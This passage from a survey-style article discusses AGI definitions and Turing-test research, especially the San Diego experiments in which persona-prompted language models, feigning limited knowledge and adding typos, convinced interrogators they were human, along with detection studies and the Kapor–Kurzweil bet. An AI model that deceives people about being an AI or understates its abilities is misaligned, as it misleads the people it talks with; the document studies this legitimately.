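- Level 2, "Competent", requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.
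- Level 3, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", requires the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman", means better than every human.

The scale includes both average and gifted performance, so it doesn't require choosing one as the standard. But its percentiles refer to skilled adults, and the 50th percentile of people with a skill may be the 95th percentile of people in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general even though breadth also comes in degrees.

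*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a single well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each ability ten points out of a hundred. A system that solves all the tasks scores 100% and counts as an AGI. The standard deliberately excludes "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people know between them.

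GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are more useful now for showing how the definition works. A score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 beat 57% of people. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A well-educated adult who could form no new memories would need constant care, yet lacking this ability lowers the score by only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises this kind of averaging because strength in one area can hide weakness in another. The criticism doesn't apply to the threshold itself, since a system can reach 100% only by having no gaps.

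Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a looser definition of AGI in 2023. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* quotes him as likening it to "a median human that you could hire as a coworker". Some critics took this as a prediction that AI would easily replace people of average skill.

Altman's phrase describes two different people, the median human and the median colleague at a technology company. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler objects that the median IQ is 100, and that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs more than that. Miessler puts the bar for a competent colleague in such work at about 120. On the usual scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, about one person in eleven scores 120 or more.

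OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", rather than by comparison with the median person. This standard compares a system with the people who now do each job, so the bar is higher for an actuary's work than for a cashier's. Money has depended on the wording, and in October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract so that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

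People on opposite sides can accuse each other of moving the goalposts because there are so many reference humans to choose from. Legg has defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, called this "a subtle redefinition" that dramatically moved the goalposts from where he and Legg had put them a year earlier. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang had defined nothing, but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts the other way. It complained that Marcus, who helped write the well-educated-adult definition, had since turned to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more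 like superintelligence.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose an AI system is exactly as good at mathematics as the median American adult. Whether its mathematical ability is "human-level" depends on the definition, as this table shows.

| Definition | Reference human | Verdict on the system's mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's remark | A median person whom one could hire | Meets the first half; meets the second only for jobs with little mathematics |
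| Legg's minimal AGI, in The Decoder | Most people, on typical tasks | About on the line |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Slightly below the median |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Falls short |
| "Levels of AGI" | Skilled adults | Probably "Emerging", the lowest level for an AI |
| OpenAI's charter | The people who now do each job | Falls short in accountancy, engineering and similar work |
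| Legg's full AGI | The most exceptional people | Far below |

Burnell and colleagues' baseline excludes the 9% of adults without a high-school diploma. If all of them were in the bottom half, a system that beat 50 of every 100 adults would beat only 41 of the remaining 91, which would put it at the 45th percentile. If mathematics were one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, a system that matched the average adult would have a significant cognitive weakness.

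Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics ten points, two each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Their sample arithmetic question concerns a girl called Janet, who has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones and buys 6 bags of 9 blue pens and 2 bags of 6 red pens. Most adults could work out that she has 98. The calculus question asks for the value of *k* that makes this true:

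$$\int_0^\infty kxe^{-2x}\,dx = 1$$

The integral of *xe*<sup>−2*x*</sup> over that range is 1/4, so *k* is 4, but the median adult has probably never learned to calculate such an integral. The system would plausibly score four out of ten in math, as GPT-4 did, with full marks for arithmetic and none for calculus. Even with full marks in everything else, it would total 94%, so it wouldn't be an AGI.

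The sample algebra question suggests that the standard is higher than "well-educated" implies. The integers *a*, 720 and *b* form an increasing geometric sequence, and the task is to find the sum of the digits of the smallest possible *b*. (The smallest *b* is 768, so the answer is 21.) Many lawyers and historians, whom most people would call well educated, would struggle with that.

The system's rating under "Levels of AGI" depends on who counts as "skilled". The system is well below the median for people who use mathematics at work, but it comes close to "Competent", the next level up, if anyone who finished school counts as skilled.

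Tools would change all these results. A reader of Todd's essay remarked that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with a program such as Mathematica. With that program, the median adult could probably solve the integral too. Burnell and colleagues therefore want people and machines to have the same access to tools.

### Armstrong's objection: machines built to pass

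All these definitions measure ability directly, whereas a Turing test measures it through conversation. In *The flawed Turing test*, Armstrong argued that the first passes would therefore be misleading, whichever humans the machine had to match. He was willing to bet that the first machine to pass would not be conscious or intelligent.

His reason was Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a measure for decisions, the more others will distort it. Armstrong imagines a school inspector questioning 14-year-olds who compare factions of the French Revolution, quickly answer questions about prime numbers and play passable Mozart. The inspector is impressed, then learns that the principal knew what the questions would be and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. The pupils' answers are now weak evidence of their general education.

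Armstrong would take it as strong evidence of intelligence if an AI built to track rats across a city happened to pass a Turing test. But because nearly everyone has heard of the test, he expected the first machines to pass to be "dedicated systems, specifically designed to get through the test", which he called "super-chatterbots". They would be hard to expose in conversation but useless for anything else. If asked for a plan, for example, they would produce one that sounded good but failed.

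A commenter replied that nobody can teach to a test with no syllabus, because the interrogator may ask anything and the pass mark is however well the human witness does that day. In a follow-up post, Armstrong answered that the space of conversations may be smaller than it looks, and that the data on the internet, "combined with some reasonably cunning algorithms", might be enough to carry a conversation as well as a human does. This was a very good guess about method to have made in 2013.

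The first widely publicised claim of a pass fitted his prediction. In June 2014 Kevin Warwick, who had organised a chatbot competition, announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed. The program could do little except chat, and *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) judged that it imitated human conversation about as poorly as many other chatbots. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, Aaronson asked the program whether its success with "unsophisticated judges" pointed to a flaw in the test or in how people interpret it, and got back a message about server maintenance.

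The later and much stronger passes counted against his view. GPT-4.5, which Scientific American credits with decisively passing in 2025, was a general-purpose language model that people also used for writing, programming and answering questions. The experimenters did give it a persona prompt, but a page of instructions is far less specialized preparation than years of training for the test alone. Still, its pass is less surprising than one by a machine built for something unrelated, because developers first train language models to predict text written mostly by people, which is close to imitating a person.

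Hendrycks and colleagues' marks provide a check on Armstrong's claim that such machines would be good only at chatting. In the comments he proposed testing a system outside its speciality, such as to "have a chatterbot do calculus". GPT-4, the model in Jones and Bergen's two-party test, got no marks for calculus or planning, which is fairly close to the profile of a super-chatterbot. GPT-5, two years later, got full marks for both. GPT-4.5, the model that passed, came between the two and has no score, so the marks don't show how well the description fitted it.

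The objection is right only in that a pass means less when the builders designed the system for the test, or when its training data prepared it for the test. Armstrong proposed varying the tests, keeping them secret and going beyond what the designers had prepared for. Burnell and colleagues now recommend a similar approach to measuring AGI, with private tasks that no system has seen in training and an independent party to check the results.

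## The San Diego experiments in which language models passed

GPT-4.5's pass, which counts against Armstrong's prediction, comes from experiments that Jones and Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. They released the first results as a preprint in March 2025. The journal PNAS published the finished paper in May 2026, with an added experiment with longer conversations and a newer model.

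### Players, machines and prompts

The participants in the first experiment were 126 psychology undergraduates, who were 21 on average and took part for course credit. The second experiment repeated the first with 158 people, 39 on average, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, and nobody found out between rounds whether their verdicts had been right.

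The experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each with and without a persona prompt. For comparison, they also included two weaker systems, the earlier OpenAI model GPT-4o, without a persona, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Each interrogator was due to play one game against GPT-4.5 with the persona, one against Llama with the persona, one against either GPT-4.5 or Llama without it, and one against either ELIZA or GPT-4o. The versions with a persona therefore played about twice as many games as each of the others.

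The models without a persona still had a good deal of help. The researchers told them in the prompt that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the rules, a description of the interface, recent news, and details a real participant would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses.

The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and doesn't have "expansive world knowledge". Jones and Bergen chose it after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which this prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama did best. This selection was fair because the main experiments used new games. But the results are for the best prompt and models they had found, and an arbitrary model and prompt would probably do worse.

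They also preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. This matters more than usual here because a pass can be defined in several ways, and it would be easy to choose a convenient definition afterwards. Their main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the models with the persona. Inattentive interrogators would also produce that result, so the researchers included ELIZA as a check.

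### Win rates in the two groups

Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 five-minute games. The table gives each machine's win rate, with the number of games in brackets.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38% |
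| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21% |

(The overall figures are the paper's own. For GPT-4o and for GPT-4.5 without the persona, they differ slightly from what the counts give.)

Interrogators in both groups passed the ELIZA check, picking the real person over ELIZA significantly more often than chance. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, they picked the real person less often than chance.

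Every machine fooled the online workers more often than the undergraduates. Across all games, the undergraduates identified the human 61% of the time and the online workers 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with each other and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but they were more accurate with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gap.

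The students were not necessarily better judges. Each group supplied both the interrogators and the human witnesses, so the students may instead have been easier to recognise as human. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have students question online workers and vice versa.

The students' advantage was limited, as they still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time. The result also doesn't seem to depend on playing in English, since *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a small preregistered test in Finnish that a model passed.

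### Applying the two pass marks

Turing's forecast implies a win rate of at least 30%, and indistinguishability implies about 50%. The 50% standard is harder to apply because even a perfect imitator would rarely win exactly half of its games. Jones and Bergen therefore tested whether a machine's win rate was significantly below 50%, meaning too low to explain by bad luck. The next table shows which standards each machine met in each group.

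| Machine | At least 30% | At least 50% | Not significantly below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Both | Both | Both |
| Llama with persona | Both | Online workers | Both |
| Llama without persona | Online workers | Neither | Online workers |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | Online workers | Neither | Online workers |
| ELIZA | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| GPT-4o without persona | Neither | Neither | Neither |

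GPT-4.5 without the persona falls just short of Turing's mark among the undergraduates, at 27.7%, but clears it easily among the online workers, at 42.1%. Two more wins among the undergraduates would have put it over the mark with them too. So whether the same model with almost the same prompt fulfils Turing's forecast depends on who plays.

The first and last columns match exactly, even though one mark is much lower than the other, because the number of games was small. A win rate of 42.1% over 76 games isn't significantly below 50%, but the same rate over about 110 games would be. "Not significantly below" can mean that the machine is hard to tell from a person, or that the experiment was too small to show that people can tell them apart.

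When the groups are combined, the models without a persona pass Turing's mark but fall short of 50%. They won 36% and 38% of their games, and with 120 to 140 games each, those rates are clearly below 50%. If we assume, as before, that interrogators either detect the machine or guess, they detected GPT-4.5 without its persona in about 28% of games, so it was far from indistinguishable from a person.

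ELIZA's results suggest that the 30% mark is too easy. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games with the online workers, and two more wins would have been enough to meet Turing's forecast for the year 2000.

Llama with the persona was the borderline case, with a 45.4% win rate among undergraduates. That result is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%. Because this range includes 50%, the results from that group alone don't show whether Llama was indistinguishable from a student.

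To avoid the problem of small samples, Jones and Bergen also tested whether machines won significantly more than half of their games. This is harder, not easier, to show when an experiment is too small or many participants guess. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half of its games in both groups, and Llama with the persona did so among the online workers. These results are the paper's strongest evidence that the models passed.

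### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because both sides had to type, a typical five-minute conversation had only eight messages. The interrogator therefore chose between two witnesses after reading about four short replies from each.

Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third preregistered experiment, with 205 online workers and 396 games. Every game lasted the full fifteen minutes, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama with the persona won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

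Both language models passed again by the indistinguishability standard, although GPT-5's lead over 50% was only just significant and Llama's wasn't. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure doesn't explain the earlier passes.

That seems right, but the extra time may have helped the interrogators somewhat. GPT-5's 59% can't be compared directly with the 76% that GPT-4.5 got from online workers, because the model and the time limit both changed. Llama and ELIZA allow a better comparison because they were tested under both limits. Among online workers, Llama's score fell from 65% to 56% with the longer limit, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop could be due to chance, with a probability of about one in ten if the time limit made no difference, but both scores fell. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

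### What the interrogators asked and what they noticed

Turing expected interrogators to ask about sums, chess and sonnets, but they mostly made small talk. In 61% of games the interrogator asked about everyday matters, such as the witness's job or what they had done that day. In half of the games, the interrogator asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Some asked outright whether the witness was human (19%) or checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather (13%). Only about 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning. (A game could fall into several categories.)

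Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators in general. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences, perhaps because language models are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

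People also explained their verdicts mostly by the witness's manner. The largest group of explanations (27%) was about writing style, for example that "they had a typo". Another 23% were about the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many people just had a feeling. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who chose a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something. One wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

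The persona suited this kind of judging very well. An introverted teenager without much general knowledge can give short answers without seeming evasive and can say "no idea" to a hard question while staying in character. Displaying broad knowledge would have been out of character under the prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making human-like mistakes, not by showing knowledge.

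The persona affected win rates more than the choice of model did. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%.

The result depended on a prompt that people wrote, which might seem to undermine it. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that a language model without any would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model.

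Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, have since done something close to that. They derived a score for humanlike conversation from the San Diego transcripts and trained open models to score higher on it. In side-by-side chats, people more often judged a model trained this way to be the more human of the two.

The reply defends the claim that these systems can pass, but the prompt still affects what we can conclude about them from the pass. The models without a persona knew the goal and the rules, but apparently couldn't work out for themselves that they should act like somebody who knows less. Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Jones and Bergen did that social reasoning for the models in these games.

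### Humanlikeness and intelligence

The win rates don't put the machines in even rough order of ability, as they should if the test measured intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain calculus, while ELIZA picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. Yet GPT-4o won 21% of its games and ELIZA won 23%. Even GPT-4.5 without the persona didn't win significantly more often than ELIZA in either group.

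GPT-4.5's two results are the clearest evidence, because the same model's win rate doubled when it had a persona prompt with instructions to act less knowledgeable. GPT-4o's low score is probably also due to its prompt, since interrogators called it human 77% of the time in the two-party test, where it had a persona.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is better understood as a measure of humanlikeness than as a direct measure of intelligence. They think the two were more closely linked in 1950, when a machine's most obvious shortcoming would have been a lack of intelligence. Now that computers are good at arithmetic and chess, skill at them no longer makes a witness seem human, and people look for personality instead. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) interprets the results even more narrowly, as evidence that the models can keep up a generic human manner for a few minutes when the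 judges are strangers.

An older explanation for why a simple program might fool people is the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit such programs with human qualities. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked by how quickly quite normal people formed delusions about it, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. In the same article, the philosopher Peter Millican says ELIZA showed that people are much easier to deceive than anyone had thought, which somewhat undermines the Turing test.

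ELIZA's 23% gives this worry some support, and some interrogators may well have been gullible or inattentive. But others chose ELIZA as the human because they found it sarcastic or unhelpful. One said, "I don't think AI would be so rude." They had used ChatGPT or something like it and expected an AI to be polite and eager to help. ELIZA is so primitive that it no longer resembles what people think of as AI. These interrogators were ruling out a chatbot more than they were seeing a mind in a simple program, and the human was the only other choice.

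The ELIZA effect can't explain the passes, though, because both models with the persona won far more often than ELIZA in both groups.

Seeming humanlike in these games still took some intelligence. The model had to follow a stranger's small talk, answer odd questions sensibly and keep a made-up life story consistent, and no machine could do any of that in 1950. But nearly every adult can do these things, so a pass is evidence that a machine has that much ability and very little evidence about whether it has more. In seven out of eight games, nobody asked about reasoning or knowledge, and the persona gave the model a reason to dodge such questions when someone did.

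### Is it a cheap trick?

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had raised this objection about AI more generally a decade earlier, in *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque, 2014). He asks what we learn when a machine produces a good semblance of some behaviour through "cheap tricks" that seem to have little to do with intelligence. He argues that a science of AI should be concerned with the behaviour itself, what it depends on and how a system can achieve it, rather than with the semblance. Lower-case letters, slang and the odd typo look like good examples of such tricks.

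Jones and Bergen accept that this is partly true, since interrogators paid so much attention to style. But they argue that it can't be the full explanation in a three-party test, where the machine is compared with a real person and seeming plausible isn't enough. To win half its games, the machine has to appear more human than half of the people it meets. They conclude that a machine can't succeed through tricks alone, though it may fail for superficial reasons.

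This reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose an interrogator judges only by typos, and the human witness types carefully. A machine that puts in a typo will beat that person. A machine that wins in the side-by-side format must have seemed more human than the witness, but the interrogator may not have had a good reason for thinking so.

Other results support Jones and Bergen's conclusion better than this argument does. ELIZA relies almost entirely on tricks, and it lost more than three quarters of its games. Rahimov and colleagues gave a small language model a persona prompt too, and it won only 29% of its games in their two-window test. In the exploratory study in San Diego, GPT-4.5 and Llama did better than the other models Jones and Bergen tried. A careless "idk lol" seems to help only when the rest of the conversation makes sense, and earlier programs couldn't make sense for several minutes.

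So the tricks were probably necessary for these models to pass, but not sufficient. The experiments don't show how much each part contributed. One way to find out would have been to give the same persona prompt to weaker models in the main experiments, or to some of the human witnesses.

### How a machine can seem more human than people do

A machine can be judged human more often than the real person it is compared with, as a win rate of 73% implies, because interrogators go by their own ideas of people and AIs. Someone who writes in full sentences and knows a lot may lose to a machine that does neither.

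People also differ in how human they seem in a chat window. If every witness had a fixed score for this and interrogators always chose the witness with the higher score, a machine that won 73% of its games would outscore 73% of the people it met. Real interrogators sometimes guess, which pulls every win rate towards 50%, so the machine would outscore slightly more than 73%. Jones and Bergen compare such a machine to one that writes better poetry or code than most people.

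A machine that wins this often isn't strictly indistinguishable from people, but Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ from each other, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might regularly win because of personality or manner. Their point holds for individuals, but GPT-4.5 beat people as a group.

The contest was also uneven, because only the machine was coached. Jones and Bergen admit that the human witnesses might have done as well with the same instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. To persuade an interrogator, the machine's character didn't need to resemble the human witnesses, only to sound unlike a chatbot. GPT-4.5 played a teenager, yet it won more often among the online workers, whose average age was 39, than among the students.

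Hasan and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts suggests that the models overacted. They used only the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. They had a language model rate each witness on a list of traits, then calculated which traits predicted that the witness was human. The best predictor was keeping replies brief and casual without explaining too much, followed by small typos and uneven punctuation. Admitting ignorance was a weak predictor. But slang, playful humour, niche cultural references and natural follow-up questions all counted slightly or moderately against the witness being human, once the other traits were taken into account.

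Real people were often a bit dull. They were chatting with a stranger for course credit or a small payment, and many didn't try to be funny or ask many questions back. The weights come from one set of games and combine several machines, so they aren't a general way to spot an AI. But they fit the idea that the persona came across to interrogators as a livelier young person than the actual young people did.

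A machine can therefore pass even when its messages contain plenty of evidence that it is a machine. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two ways an interrogator can fail. Either the machine's text and human text are so alike that no judge could separate them, or there is a difference and the interrogator doesn't use it properly. A 50% win rate for the machine in the standard Turing test could result from either. But GPT-4.5's 73% must be the second kind of failure. Interrogators couldn't consistently prefer one of two witnesses unless the two differed, so they must have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

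Zhao and colleagues studied this using short written answers to questions about stories instead of live chat. People picked out the AI's answers better than chance, but had more trouble with GPT-5's than with GPT-4's. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation did far better, separating human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 93%.

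The San Diego games gave a similar result when machines judged them. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), including Jones, gave several AI systems the transcripts of the same 557 games and asked which conversation in each was with a person. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right in 89%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%.

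The persona made the language models less accurate as judges, much as it had people. Human interrogators were right 69% of the time when the machine witness had no persona and 40% when it had one. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, did about as well either way. However, it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

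These comparisons aren't entirely fair to the people. The machines could read finished transcripts, and the two language models were newer than the ones they judged, so they may have seen similar text in training. But the comparisons still show that "indistinguishable" in the San Diego experiments means indistinguishable to the people who played. Marcus similarly argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many people some of the time doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. But the researchers recruited no experts and gave nobody a chance to practise with feedback, so their results don't show how well a trained judge would do.

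## Tests with weaker witnesses, longer conversations and tougher judges

The San Diego passes depended on lay interrogators, ordinary adults as the human witnesses, five or fifteen minutes of chat, and a prompt that had outperformed others in a trial run. Other researchers made different choices, and some got very different results.

### A boy from Ukraine

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot whose pass Kevin Warwick announced in June 2014, told its judges it was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. After five-minute conversations in a competition run by the University of Reading, 33% of the judges took the program for a human. That was well below 50% but above the pass mark, which the Daily Dot (2014) gave as 30%, the figure from Turing's forecast.

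The persona helped because a strange answer counts against a witness only if a real person would rarely give it. Judges could attribute gaps in knowledge to the boy's age, and bad grammar and missed jokes to his using a foreign language.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a weak program misunderstands 60% of simple questions, a fluent adult 5%, and a 13-year-old boy writing in a foreign language 40%. A judge initially thinks the witness is equally likely to be a person or a machine, then sees one misunderstanding. If the witness claims to be a fluent adult, the odds that it is a machine are now 60 to 5, a probability of 92%. If it claims to be the boy, the odds are only 60 to 40, or 60%. Even after three misunderstandings in a row, the probability for the boy would be just 77%, still lower than for the adult after one.

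The excuse of being a boy who struggles with English helps the program less when the judge has to choose between the boy and a fluent adult, because the judge may find the boy believable and still find the adult more believable. The excuse would help most if the human witness were also a child struggling with English, but then a pass would show only that the program chats like such a child.

Goostman's persona, a Ukrainian boy, gave judges an excuse for a program that often failed to follow the conversation. GPT-4.5's persona in the San Diego test, an introverted 19-year-old who doesn't know much, looks similar, but it mostly hid what the model could do. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 could still follow the conversation but sounded too much like a chatbot.

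*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language people use about AI, calls the Turing test a test "of the gullibility of the observer". Its reason is that the result varies with the human witness's intelligence and skill with language, and with how the observer perceives the machine's answers. This is a fair description of Goostman's 33%, but it fits the San Diego results less well, because ELIZA fooled far fewer interrogators there than GPT-4.5 did.

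### A game with no time limit

In *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier experimenters had. Interrogators questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for as long as they liked, and all but one identified the machine. The researchers also ran Turing's original man-and-woman game as a benchmark.

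Rahimov and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, give the detection rate as 97%. If each participant gave one verdict and only one was wrong, there were between 29 and 39 participants. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to be clear. A machine with a true win rate of 30% would win at most one of 29 games less than once in 2,000 attempts.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games in San Diego, while GPT-4-Turbo won about 3% here. The most obvious difference is the time limit, and Rahimov and colleagues say the longer conversations gave interrogators more evidence. But GPT-5 won 59% of its fifteen-minute games in San Diego, so a longer conversation doesn't by itself expose a well-prompted model. Another small experiment suggests that time wasn't the main cause. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría tested ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp in sessions of about seven minutes, and interrogators caught it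 in nine of ten games. People who were guessing would do that well about 1% of the time.

The model and the prompt probably explain more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and even GPT-4o, without a persona, won only 21% of its games in San Diego. The persona prompt used there doubled GPT-4.5's win rate.

That still leaves the gap between 21% and 3%, which may be partly due to differences between the interrogators. In San Diego, almost a quarter of them picked ELIZA over a real person, so even a very poor machine would probably win some games there. Temtsin and colleagues' participants made only one mistake in total. They must have been paying attention, although Rahimov and colleagues note that the researchers neither quizzed them beforehand nor paid a bonus for right answers. Perhaps having no time limit let them continue until they were sure, while the San Diego interrogators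 ran out of time when they were still in doubt.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test GPT-4-Turbo at both time limits, with and without the San Diego persona, using interrogators from the same group. For now, the 3% result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed under those conditions, but it does little to show that language models in general fail when people have enough time.

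Results from other experiments are mixed on whether more conversation helps judges. In the Finnish test that a language model passed, judges gave repeated verdicts as the conversation went on. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports 178 verdicts over 36 games, of which 37% were right, 39% wrong and 24% undecided. Among the final verdicts, 47% were right, 44% wrong and 8% undecided. By the end, most judges had made up their minds, but those who had were still right only about half the time.

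*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real online group discussions from ones that language models had written. Participants identified the human discussion 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. But they could only read the discussions, and someone who can ask good questions should benefit more from extra time.

### Twenty-four hours of interviews

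The Turing test with the longest conversations is the subject of a bet between Mitchell Kapor and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

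*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules the two men worked out together. Three judges interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people, whom the rules call "foils". Each interview lasts two hours, so each judge spends eight hours interviewing and the whole trial takes twenty-four. At the San Diego rate of about 22 messages in fifteen minutes, each interview would have about 176 messages. All the candidates may invent their life stories, and the judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

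The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking condition is stricter than it sounds, because even a perfect imitator would fail it in 7 trials out of 16. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart, each judge's ranking is a random shuffle. The computer meets the condition if no more than one foil has a higher median rank. Working through the possible rankings shows that this happens 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. (It would be exactly half if there were no ties, but ties count in the computer's favor.) A real person who secretly took the computer's place would fail just as often.

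A full session consists of at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. If the trials are independent and only the ranking condition is considered, a perfect imitator would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time. The committee that runs the test may have to decide how many passes are required before it can settle the bet.

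The committee also chooses the judges, who need not be experts. Kurzweil or a representative holds one of its three seats, Kapor or a representative holds another, and the two try to agree on a neutral third member. Kapor's side has reason to ask for judges who know how to catch a language model, and the rules allow this. They do exclude people whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, including by an external computer. Read strictly, this would bar judges and foils from getting help from a chatbot. That condition was easier to meet in 2002.

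After the Goostman announcement in 2014, The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the money. He didn't, because Goostman had taken a much easier test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. It also reports that he was optimistic in 2002 because he thought reverse-engineering the human brain would let programs think like people. The models that have since done well in shorter tests were built mainly by training on human text.

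The bet was still unsettled in October 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, then put the chance that an AI would pass the wager's test before 2030 at 85%. They were answering a question that Barnett (2020) had opened, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Metaculus (2022) also asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". The median forecast was May 2029, which implies only a little better than an even chance before 2030. Different people may have answered the two questions, but forecasters seem to expect the wager's judges to be easier to fool than informed and hostile ones.

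The San Diego results make a pass look more likely than it did in 2014, but they don't win the bet for Kurzweil. An interview eight times as long gives a model many more chances to contradict itself, and nobody knows how quickly the errors would add up.

### Captions, colours and eye movements

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, but with very short tests. Their paper, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in October in Nature Human Behaviour, covers 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results in detail.

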